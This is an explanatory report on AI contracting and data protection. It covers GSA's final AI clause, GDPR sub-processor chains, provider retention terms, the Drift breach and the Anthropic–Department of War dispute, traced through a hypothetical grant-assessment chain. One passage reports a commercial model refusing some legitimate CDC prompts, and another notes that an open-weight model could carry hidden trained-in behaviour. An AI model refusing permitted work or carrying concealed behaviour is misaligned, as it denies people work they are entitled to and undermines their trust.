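GSA issued the final text at the end of September in memo RGO-2026-01, as a class deviation like those now changing the FAR. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, could use the clause at once and may also add it to existing contracts. The clause stays in effect until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation, which would require another round of public comment.

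GSA dropped the four roles and largely adopted Nvidia's principle. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says a subcontractor is now any firm that processes, transmits or handles Government Data and sells goods or services "in connection with the contract" to the prime contractor or to another firm below it. The prime contractor must pass the clause down to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors an LLM that processes such data as part of what the government is buying.

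The clause therefore has to reach only firms that both handle the data and do one of the listed AI tasks. A company that only stores encrypted backups of the grant files would be a subcontractor, but it would probably perform none of those tasks. The vendor's cloud account may be older than the grant contract. Under the definition, it can presumably still count once grant pages pass through it, although lawyers could argue over the phrase "in connection with the contract".

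The table applies the three versions to the grant chain, assuming that the agency's contract contains the clause. The entries for June are inferences from the role names.

| Firm | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Service Provider | Probably integrator or service provider | Flow-down applies: it handles the files and operates the agent |
| Cloud platform that runs the general model | Service Provider | Probably operator | Flow-down applies: it handles the text and operates the model |
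| Developer of the general model, if no text reaches it | Service Provider | Developer | Outside: it handles no Government Data |
| Translation firm | Service Provider | Probably operator | Flow-down applies: it handles pages and runs a model |
| Developer of the open-weight model | Arguably Service Provider | Developer | Outside: it handles no Government Data |

The vendor's technical choices can now decide whether a model developer has any obligations under the clause. The clause covers the developer if the vendor connects directly to the developer's own service, because the developer then handles the text, but not if the vendor uses the general model through a cloud platform that keeps the text away from the developer.

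#### Best efforts, attestations and standard terms

Under the final clause, the prime contractor must use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence when it selects and oversees subcontractors. American courts generally read "best efforts" as a duty to try hard rather than to succeed, though they differ on how much effort it requires. The contractor demonstrates compliance through flow-down clauses, attestations from subcontractors and records of its due diligence.

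Suppose the consultancy reads the vendor's terms, asks who else will receive the files and obtains a signed statement that nobody will keep them. The translation firm keeps them anyway. Under the March draft, the consultancy would have been responsible for the translation firm's breach. Under the final clause, it can argue that it did all the vetting GSA required. The agency can reply that the prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, as Will reports, and that vetting is only one part of that responsibility. The outcome would be uncertain, but the consultancy has a much better defence than it would have had in March.

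Attestations may be the most practical part of the arrangement, because a model provider that refuses to negotiate with one consultancy might still sign a standard statement for all its government customers. The statement's usefulness would depend on its wording. For example, "We do not train on customer data by default" is weaker than a promise that no grant file will ever enter a training set.

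The clause takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements. These include click-wrap terms, which a buyer accepts by clicking a button, and browse-wrap terms, which supposedly bind anyone who uses a website. Like any order-of-precedence rule, the clause's priority binds only the parties to the agency's contract. The consultancy cannot excuse itself to the agency by pointing to a supplier's click-through terms, but those terms still govern what the supplier owes the consultancy.

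#### Notices

The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the GSA clause. The defence cybersecurity clause sets the same time limit but also requires subcontractors to report directly to the Pentagon. Because the GSA clause places the duty to notify on the contractor, if the translation firm discovers that it has stored the letters, that information has to pass through the vendor and then the consultancy before it reaches the agency, unless the subcontracts provide a shorter route.

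The contractor has a separate duty to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially increases biased outputs, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the system less accurate or less capable. Zava (2026), a technology writer advising private buyers, notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not an advance warning. In a long chain, a consultancy that never tests the general model may never identify a change, in which case the seven days never start.

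Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to the old and new models at the same time, for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. When a third party controls the retirement, the contractor only has to tell the government within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Those 61 days leave room for a 30-day comparison, but Anthropic chose the period, and a contractor that resells the model can't extend it.

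#### Records and tests

The clause also requires some evidence of what happened inside an agentic system. The contractor must provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, model routing decisions, sources retrieved and human reviewers' access, through a documented connection that the government's software can use. The grant agency could learn from a routing record that one page of a file went to a translation agent, and it might not have known about the translation firm before then.

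The duty covers only what the system performs and records, so it is weakest where a vendor logs little. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor may provide an interim method while making best efforts to develop it. Zava suggests asking for one such summary during a trial and looking for what is missing. That is good advice for the grant agency too, because a log that stops when the document-analysis agent hands over a page would not help the agency trace the mistranslated letter.

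The government can also run its own automated benchmarks on the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. This is a better check than testing the model alone, since the fault may come from the agent built around it. The government may suspend use of the LLM at any time, without having to prove who caused the failure. Financial consequences are more limited, since the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order.

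At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data and document the deletion. Zava notes that this duty extends to copies, backups, caches and the weights of models fine-tuned for the government. This is useful for the grant files, but it comes late, because the agency wanted nobody to keep the files at all and a contract may run for years.

#### Open models

The final clause treats downloadable models differently according to how much the developer publishes. The developer of a *fully open model* makes its architecture, parameters, code and datasets available for public inspection. An *open-LLM component* is free and open-source software that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the parameters but not the training code or data.

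Prime contractors don't have to pass down requirements about origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control for fully open models and open-LLM components. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models. Few developers publish their training data, so the exception excludes most models a firm might download.

It is plausible to treat fully open models differently from open-weight ones, because outsiders can search a fully open model's code and data for signs of tampering but can learn much less about how a developer made a model from its parameters alone. Running an open-weight model on the translation firm's own servers keeps the applicants' letters away from the developer, but the model could still have hidden behaviour that the developer trained into it.

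In the grant chain, the developer of the open-weight model no longer has to accept a clause, which deals with PSC's objection. But the consultancy still has to pass the foreign-control requirements down to the translation firm, which needs to know who made its model. The firm can usually find the developer's name and country in minutes, though finding out who ultimately controls the developer may take much longer.

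### The government's reasons and the reactions

A GSA spokesperson said in general terms that the agency had used the feedback to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens", clarify the definitions and obligations, and improve "commercial workability". The change in the flow-down rule fits these aims, since a clause that no model provider will sign gives the government little protection and may leave it with fewer sellers.

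Most of the published reaction concerned political bias and data protection, not subcontractors. The June draft had required contractors to follow "unbiased AI principles" from a 2025 executive order. The final text mostly drops the term and requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was less comfortable with the final text, which still lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry did not know exactly what that phrase meant.

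This matters because a prime contractor can pass down the chain only the requirements it can explain. The consultancy could tell the translation firm to delete a page within an hour, but it would struggle to explain what unsolicited ideological content looks like in a translated grant application.

Tillipman also welcomed a new definition, "government usage context", which resembles a test she proposed in July. It covers records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal, alone or in combination, how the government works. For example, a vendor's logs might record that an agency suddenly ran ten times as many checks on applications from one region. Even if none of the entries contains an applicant's letter, together they may reveal an investigation.

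The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final text a "significant improvement" on the drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, also saw many improvements but said that several areas could still keep companies out of the public-sector market. This matters for flow-down because the consultancy can accept the clause only if it finds an AI vendor willing to accept it too.

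### Does the clause cover the grant files?

The agency in the example is buying assessments. Consultancy staff use the vendor's document-analysis agent and send the agency a list of scores and recommended refusals, so officials never use the agent themselves.

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies where the government is procuring an LLM, chatbot, agentic system or similar product in which the LLM is a material feature. It has no effect when LLM use is limited to the contractor's internal systems. The exclusion, as Will describes it, covers AI that contractors use internally and neither deliver to the government nor let it access, unless the contracting officer identifies the use as covered. On this description, the consultancy can read all 10,000 files with AI and have no obligations to the agency under the clause.

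The agency could argue otherwise, because the agent runs on the vendor's servers and sends pages to a cloud platform and a translation firm, none of which are the consultancy's internal systems. The consultancy would answer that "internal" describes who uses the tool, not where it runs. It could add that the agency ordered a consulting service rather than an AI product.

The files also may not be Government Data. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the June definition as covering everything the government submits to the LLM and everything the LLM generates in performing the contract. Here the consultancy submits the files. If the same wording applied, a strict reader might conclude that the clause protects the translation of an applicant's letter but not the letter itself. Probably no one intended this, and a court might well treat the consultancy as submitting the files on the government's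 behalf.

The consultancy probably has the stronger case on the exclusion, because the scope of the clause depends on what the government is buying. An agency that wants the clause to apply should settle this before the work begins. The contracting officer can identify the consultancy's AI use as covered, and the contract can state that the grant files are Government Data no matter who uploads them.

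Some exclusion for internal use is reasonable. Without one, a contractor whose staff used a chatbot to arrange a meeting might have to pass a federal clause down to the chatbot's provider. But an email about a meeting carries much less risk than an applicant's bank details. GSA could have separated the two cases by asking whether the contractor's AI handles sensitive government data, as it does when deciding which subcontractors to cover. Under the final text, coverage can depend on whether agency officials have access to the AI. The clause may bind the vendor, the cloud platform and the translation firm if one official can use the document-analysis agent, but the same companies may handle the same letters without being bound if no official can.

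Even when the clause applies, it protects the files better than it meets the agency's other two requirements. It protects them through the flow-down and the duty to delete. It does not forbid an agent to contact applicants, although the contractor must report a change that weakens the system's behavioural constraints. It also does not require a person to review each refusal. The government gets a record of human reviewers' access if the system keeps one, but a consultant can open a file and approve the refusal without reading the letter. The agency has to write the ban on contact and the review requirement itself, and arrange for the right firms to accept them.

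### Australia starts with the seller's own use

Australia's model clauses cover the case GSA left out. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on buying technology, publishes AI clauses that departments can adapt for their contracts. Version 2.0 has separate parts for buying an AI system and for sellers that use AI to deliver a service. The part on sellers' use is broadly about disclosure and permission. The buyer should know that the seller is using AI and be able to set limits on it, and the seller remains responsible for the work.

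An Australian case shows why a customer might want this. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to partly refund a government department for a report worth about A$440,000, after an academic found that it cited works that did not exist. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model. The department had bought a report, not an AI tool, so a clause limited to AI products would probably not have applied. The department could still seek a refund because Deloitte owed it a sound report, regardless of the software it used.

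If the grant agency were Australian and used these clauses, the consultancy would have to tell the agency that it planned to use the document-analysis agent before sending the agent any files. The agency could then ask whether the vendor uses other companies' models and where the foreign-language pages go. It could also refuse permission for the agent and pay for people to read the files. Under the GSA clause, an agency that buys only assessments may never have a reason to ask these questions.

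Disclosure has limits in a nested chain. The consultancy can name the vendor's agent because the consultancy bought it, but may not know about the translation firm. If the agent chooses translation services at runtime, even the vendor cannot name them all in advance unless the agency requires a fixed list of approved firms.

The model clauses also have no force until a department puts them into a contract. Even then they bind only the seller, so the consultancy would still need matching terms from the firms below it. The GSA clause has more developed rules for those firms, while the Australian clauses are more likely to apply to the consultancy itself. An agency drafting its own contract could combine the two approaches by requiring the consultancy to disclose any AI that will read grant files and applying the flow-down to every firm that receives any page of them.

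## Duties about data: processors, sub-processors and AI services

For personal data, European law already gives an agency that combination. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a firm to disclose whom it brings in to handle the data and to pass its own duties on to them by contract. Grant files contain plenty of personal data, such as applicants' names, bank details and letters.

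Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a firm that handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the grant agency is in the EU, it is the controller, the consultancy is its processor, and the agent vendor, the cloud platform and the translation firm are sub-processors. These roles depend on what each organisation does, whatever the contract calls it.

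### How Article 28 builds the chain

Under Article 28, the agency may use only processors that give "sufficient guarantees" of proper protection. Its contract must require the consultancy to process the data only on the agency's documented instructions, keep it confidential and secure, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The agency can include its bans on storage and training in those instructions.

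The consultancy needs the agency's written authorisation to bring in the vendor. A specific authorisation approves a named firm for a particular task. If the agency doesn't answer a request for one, the request counts as refused, according to *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. A general authorisation lets the consultancy add or replace firms, but it must tell the agency about each change beforehand so that the agency can object. The change usually goes ahead if the agency doesn't object.

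The consultancy must then impose "the same data protection obligations" on the vendor, and the vendor must impose them on the translation firm. The wording may differ as long as the substance is the same. If a firm further down fails to meet these obligations, the consultancy remains fully liable to the agency for that firm's performance.

So far this resembles a flow-down clause written by Parliament rather than by the customer. But if somebody forgets to pass the clause on to a translation firm, the GDPR still requires the firm to follow the controller's instructions, secure the data, keep records and report breaches to the controller. Thomas Helbing's *Controllers and Processors*, a German lawyer's guide, adds that a processor is directly liable to the people whose data it handles. An applicant could therefore claim compensation from the translation firm without having a contract with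 it, and a regulator could fine the firm.

By law, a processor that decides to use data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the translation firm trained a model on applicants' letters without being instructed to, it would need its own legal basis for the training, and it would probably struggle to find one.

But the GDPR sets only general duties. If the agency wants pages deleted within an hour, it has to pass that deadline down the chain by contract, because Article 28 requires deletion only after the service ends. A charity's confidential budget that names nobody may fall outside the GDPR. A translation firm outside the EU may not be directly subject to it either, in which case most of the firm's duties would also have to come from the contract.

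### What the agency must know and check

The Danish regulator asked the Board in July 2024 how far down the chain a controller's duties reach, which an earlier joint investigation of public bodies' cloud services had left unclear. Under the answer the Board adopted that October, the agency should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor "readily available at all times", and a description of what each one does. This applies whatever the risk. The consultancy should supply this information unprompted and keep it current.

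One reason is that applicants have a right to know who received their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who asks is generally entitled to the recipients' identities, not just a category such as "IT providers". An agency can't name the translation firm if it doesn't know about it. The agency also needs the list to react quickly to a breach, or to reach the next firm down if one in the middle goes bankrupt.

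Whatever the risk, the agency must verify that the firms in the chain offer sufficient guarantees. It may rely on what the consultancy tells it and ask for more if the information looks incomplete or wrong, but for high-risk processing it should check more of that information itself. Possible methods include questionnaires, certificates, outside audit reports and visits. Grant decisions that affect people's livelihoods would probably justify more than a questionnaire.

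The agency doesn't have to collect every sub-processing contract. It should have a process for sampling them, and should ask for a specific one when it doubts that a firm complies, for instance after a breach, or when a regulator wants to see it. The EDPB also concedes that clauses alone cannot show that a firm does what it promised, and the defence audits found much the same about cybersecurity clauses.

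#### Is this workable in a long chain?

Before the EDPB's Opinion, controllers often identified only the first line of sub-processors, according to Freshfields' *EDPB Opinion* (2025). BSA, the software trade association, called the demand to identify every processor in the chain "unrealistic" for both cloud providers and their customers, as HSF Kramer's *All the way down, as the EDPB highlights its high expectations* reports. BSA expected a heavy burden on small businesses and no real gain in protection. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the task difficult for every controller and probably impossible for small ones, which often buy software that relies on long chains of sub-processors. Boardman thought the only practical solution was online portals that generate the lists of sub-processors automatically.

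The number of sub-processors can grow quickly with each tier. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names 19 outside companies as of 9 July. If each of them used 19 others, the first two tiers would have 19 + 19 × 19 = 380 entries, and the third would add 6,859.

The real figure would be much lower, because the same few cloud companies appear repeatedly and many listed firms never handle a particular customer's data. OpenAI's customer-support companies, for example, receive data only if the customer shares it in a support case. Nobody has to trace the whole chain alone. The vendor knows the translation firm because it has an account there, and the translation firm knows its own hosting company, so the agency can assemble the full chain if each firm sends its list upwards. BSA's objection is persuasive for a small business that would have to do this by email, but less so for cloud companies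 that already track their suppliers with software.

A complete list could still be nearly useless to an applicant. Boardman doubts that people will benefit from so much disclosure, and an applicant could not tell from 380 names which of them had read the letter about a partner's funding.

#### Rulings and reform since the Opinion

In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that data without direct identifiers may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. If the vendor removed names before sending a page for translation, the translation firm might therefore be free of the GDPR. The agency would still have to disclose the firm, because the Court judged the duty to tell people about recipients from the position of the organisation that collected the data. A letter in which somebody describes their village, illness and job is also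 hard to anonymise.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would relax the rules on reporting data breaches but would not change the structure of Article 28.

The same month, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse concluded that organisations could use Microsoft 365 in compliance with the GDPR. This followed three years of negotiation over seven deficiencies in Microsoft's earlier terms. One was insufficient warning of new sub-processors, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Microsoft responded with a detailed list of sub-processors and a commitment to six months' notice for most new ones. Six months later it shortened the notice for AI sub-processors to 30 days.

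### What AI services promise

| Provider | Warning of a new sub-processor | Customer's options | If the dispute continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Notice of any change to the list | Object within 30 days | After another 30 days, either side may end the affected service |
| Anthropic | "Reasonable notice" before the firm gets access | Object within 15 days, or the customer is deemed to consent | Talks in good faith |
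| Microsoft, for AI functions | 30 days | Switch the firm off until at least six months after the notice | The customer may cancel without penalty |
| Microsoft, for other functions | Six months | Object or cancel | The customer may cancel without penalty |

The figures come from OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* and Microsoft's terms of 22 May 2026, as PPC Land reports them. A plausible reason for Microsoft's change is that AI suppliers and models change faster than a six-month cycle allows. The off switch also gives customers more control than a right to object alone. But an organisation that has to assess the privacy risk, consult its data protection officer and get a decision from its managers may find 30 days short.

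A customer that objects to a sub-processor can lose the service. Rejecting one of Microsoft's sub-processors may mean cancelling a whole suite, including email and document storage. Under OpenAI's terms, OpenAI can end the affected service if it and the customer fail to agree. A large bank might win a concession by objecting, but a consultancy with 40 employees would more likely lose its supplier.

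The "customer" in these terms is the account holder, which in the grant chain is the agent vendor. Suppose the vendor uses Anthropic's service directly and receives notice of a new sub-processor. If the vendor takes a week to forward the notice and the consultancy takes another, the agency has one of the 15 days left. Any objection from the vendor is due within the same 15 days, so the agency's answer would have to go back through the consultancy to the vendor that day.

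OpenAI's standard terms treat its own addendum, the service agreement and the customer's settings as the customer's documented instructions. This is practical for a service with many customers and satisfies the form of Article 28, but it means that the provider writes most of the controller's instructions, which it then promises to follow.

Liability is also narrower than the statute suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept responsibility for their sub-processors, but only within the liability limits of their general agreements. Those limits can't reduce what an applicant may claim under the GDPR.

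#### One AI company inside another's product

Since January 2026, Microsoft has listed Anthropic as a sub-processor, so customers can use Claude models in Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, under Microsoft's data terms. A single task can involve models from more than one developer. For example, Copilot's Researcher agent can use one company's model to write a report and then another company's model to improve it.

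Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent advisory firm, explains that the data goes from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States. If consultancy staff pasted an applicant's letter into Copilot, the letter could pass through Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon. Anthropic had 18 sub-processors of its own on 10 June 2026, according to StackPosture (2026), a site that tracks vendors' security documents. They included Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so following the lists of sub-processors from Microsoft can lead back to Microsoft.

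This arrangement supports the agency's ban on training. Microsoft lets its sub-processors use data only for the service it hired them to provide, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid training on customer content from paid services. Such promises suit a provider with many business customers because nearly all of those customers want the same thing.

#### Retention follows the model

The ban on keeping files fares much worse. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page, lists models whose capabilities the company considers risky enough to need extra safeguards, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default, or longer for a safety investigation or a legal duty. Its reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The reason is fair, but keeping this data directly conflicts with the agency's rule that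 nobody may keep the files.

The retention policy applies wherever another company offers the model, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A vendor may therefore be unable to keep the text from the developer by using a cloud platform. If Anthropic holds the retained text, it would probably also be handling Government Data under the GSA clause.

Eligible customers, however, can temporarily use the models without retention for their own internal applications, and some products built on Claude may offer the same to business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Whether the agency's rule holds could depend on an agreement between the vendor and Anthropic that the agency has never seen.

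Retention can also change who is responsible to whom. When Microsoft offered Claude Fable 5 as a preview in Copilot, it warned that the model provider, "not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed". A Microsoft notice reposted in itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)* described Anthropic as an "independent processor" for that model. So an administrator who enabled the model moved the data from Microsoft's terms to Anthropic's, and Microsoft was probably no longer responsible for Anthropic's conduct. The model was off by default, so enabling it was at least a deliberate choice. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention rule.

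### Weeks of notice, seconds to choose

Suppose the document-analysis agent finds a letter in Georgian, which the usual translation firm cannot handle. Within three seconds, the agent searches a directory, picks another translation agent and sends it the letter. The company behind the new agent is now a sub-processor that nobody has authorised.

A notice sent afterwards doesn't fix this, because Article 28 requires authorisation before the vendor engages the firm. An objection two weeks later wouldn't help either, since the firm would already have the letter. The notice periods in the table therefore can't just be shortened and left to run while the agent works.

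The contract is less of an obstacle than the notice. Article 28 allows electronic contracts, so the translation company could publish suitable terms and the vendor's software could accept them immediately. The opportunity to object is harder to speed up, because it exists so that someone at the agency can consider whether the translation company should see applicants' letters.

The agency might try to consider new firms in advance by authorising any translation firm that meets written criteria, such as servers in the EU, a current security certificate and no storage. The EDPB recommends criteria to guide a processor's choice under a general authorisation, but the processor must still announce each new firm. The GDPR sets no minimum notice period, though the EDPB wants a "sufficient timeframe". A lawyer could argue that the agency has its chance to object even if its software takes only a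 second to apply criteria that staff had approved. That argument might succeed for a restaurant menu, but it looks weak for letters about applicants' finances, because the agency also has to verify the firm's guarantees, and a certificate in a directory is little evidence of them.

#### Choosing from a pre-approved list

A safer solution is to separate approving firms from choosing among them. The vendor proposes, say, eight translation firms before the work starts, the agency has its 30 days to object, and the agent can then choose any approved firm in seconds. The vendor can add firms to the list after the usual notice. Microsoft's arrangement works somewhat like this, since the customer learns which companies may supply models and can switch one off before anyone uses it.

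The vendor's software has to enforce this list of approved firms, and each approved firm needs its own list. The same is true of a list of firms that have signed a flow-down clause.

The vendor needs to keep a record of every transfer, and that record has to reach the agency, because approving firms in advance doesn't show which of them received what. If an applicant asks who read the Georgian letter, "one of these eight companies" is a poor answer, since the GDPR generally gives applicants a right to know the actual recipients of their data.

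If none of the eight firms reads Georgian, the agent has to stop and ask a person, who can find a human translator or seek approval for a ninth firm. This is a small inconvenience for one letter in 10,000 files. But an agent whose whole purpose was to find the best supplier for each page would lose most of its value.

#### Keeping the data inside one boundary

The other solution lets the agent change models without sending the data to a new company. Article 28 concerns the firms that handle data, not the models they run. If the vendor downloads five open-weight translation models and runs them on servers it already uses, the agent can switch between them freely without adding a sub-processor. Somebody must still check that the Georgian model translates well, but using it doesn't change who has the letter.

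This removes the conflict with the notice period more completely than a list does, but it limits the agent to models that the vendor can run itself or that its existing cloud provider can run without sending data elsewhere. The vendor has to check the second option carefully, as the retention rule for Covered Models shows. Anthropic plans to release, in phases from autumn 2026, an arrangement that lets customers keep the retained monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. That could put a powerful hosted model inside the boundary, though the data would still exist for the retention period.

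Companies also use "boundary" for a geographical area, which limits where data goes rather than who handles it. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, for example, is a commitment about where it stores and processes data. A letter can pass through four companies without leaving the EU, and a single company can send it overseas. By default, Anthropic may route traffic to the United States, Australia and selected countries in Europe and Asia, though customers can choose the location. It stores data in the United States.

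Default settings can also change where data is processed. Microsoft at first switched Anthropic's models off for customers in the EU and the UK because the processing takes place outside its EU boundary. According to a Microsoft page, a separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint is on by default for European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026. For existing customers who kept the default, processing in Excel and PowerPoint could move outside the boundary from 4 May, according to another Microsoft notice, reposted in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. An agency that relies on such a boundary therefore has to put it in the contract and check the settings regularly.

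### The Drift breach

A boundary doesn't help much if an outside service can get through it. Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, talked to visitors on companies' websites and exchanged information with those companies' customer databases at Salesforce. It did this with access tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without a password.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Its researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Months earlier, the attackers had entered the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce or misbehaviour by the AI, because the tokens gave them access that the companies had granted to Drift.

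The internet company Cloudflare, one of the victims, announced that the attackers had taken the text of customers' support cases, in which it found 104 of its own access tokens. It told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case, including passwords, as compromised. Many of these customers had probably never heard of Drift, which was two steps removed from the company they had chosen.

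If the consultancy had stored applicants' letters in such a database, a full list of sub-processors and connected services would have helped the agency find out quickly whether the attack affected it. The list would not have stopped the theft, but deleting each letter after its assessment would have limited what the attackers could take. So would giving the chat agent a token that could add new contacts but not read old files.

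## Duties about behaviour: instructions, usage policies and licences

An agent could break the agency's third requirement by emailing an applicant, even if every company in the grant chain deleted its files on time. The requirement is a contract term between firms, but a model responds to the text in its input, so somebody has to rewrite the term as an instruction. In the grant chain, an engineer at the agent vendor would probably do this and put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before any user request. If the document-analysis agent passes work to another agent, that message has to include the ban as well.

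Model providers also set limits, which pass in the opposite direction. A provider's usage policy lists what nobody may do with its model, and it reaches the agency through the cloud platform, the vendor and the consultancy. The developer of an open-weight model can put similar limits in the licence.

### How a provider binds firms it never deals with

The vendor accepts the usage policy when it opens its account. Such terms commonly make the account holder responsible for what its users do, so the vendor has to repeat the policy's limits in its terms with the consultancy, and the consultancy has to enforce them among its staff. A cloud platform that resells the model likewise has to pass the limits on to the vendor. If consultancy staff break the policy, the provider can suspend the vendor's account, which would also cut off the vendor's other clients. The agency cannot threaten the translation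 firm with anything comparable.

People can run a downloaded model without an account, so some licences require anyone who distributes the model to include its use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreements. The Responsible AI Licenses, which developers began to use widely in 2022, and Google's terms for its early Gemma models both contain this requirement. Unlike a government flow-down clause, it comes from the supplier rather than the customer. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) notes that Meta's licence for its Llama models also included an acceptable use policy.

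A provider can also build its limits into the product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training to follow human values, safeguards that detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and a usage policy. Trained behaviour doesn't depend on any contract, because it stays in the model wherever the model is used.

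It can also surprise a customer. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Anthropic resolved this with the government and outside partners. The grant agency would have the same problem if the general model refused to read an application about a dangerous virus, and three companies would separate the agency from the developer.

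### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A vendor can usually comply with both the agency's prohibitions and the provider's. If the agency forbids contact with applicants and the provider forbids election propaganda, the vendor avoids both. A conflict arises when one side demands a permission that the other refuses. GSA's March draft might have created such a conflict with its licence for "any lawful Government purpose", and Anthropic and the Department of War had one in 2026.

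Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through Anthropic's partner platforms. These partners had agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Their policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for buying AI services. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and on 26 February it refused.

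The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

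#### The contractors in between

A defence contractor that built Claude into a product could have made two incompatible promises. Its contract with the department would allow any lawful use, while its terms with Anthropic would forbid two of those uses. An order-of-precedence clause in the defence contract would not release it from its promise to Anthropic. Even if it never ran a surveillance programme, the contractor could be in breach by granting the department a permission it had no right to give.

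The designation ended this conflict by excluding the supplier. It stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported in April, and the department also prohibited them from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Few customers can exclude a supplier in this way. If the grant agency disliked a provider's policy, it could only ask the consultancy to find a vendor that uses another model.

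#### What each side argued

Anthropic argued from its knowledge of Claude that the model was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also believed that AI enabled forms of domestic surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

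The department argued that a vendor should not decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was more about who sets the limits than about any planned operation.

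In court, the government relied heavily on the argument that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models after the company's public criticism. Two of the three appeal judges seemed receptive at the hearing. Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. However, every large model is unpredictable, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

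The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" in the department's work. Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. This weakens the claim that Anthropic held a veto, since it could not have blocked a forbidden use as it happened. It also weakens the policy as a safeguard, because Anthropic would have needed someone else to tell it about a breach.

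#### Where the case stands

The dispute went to two courts because the government made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and that one of the designations had no proper basis. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

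On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other statute, a 2018 procurement security law. The court found, by two votes to one, "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude in its systems by the department or its contractors was a national security risk. Judge Henderson dissented.

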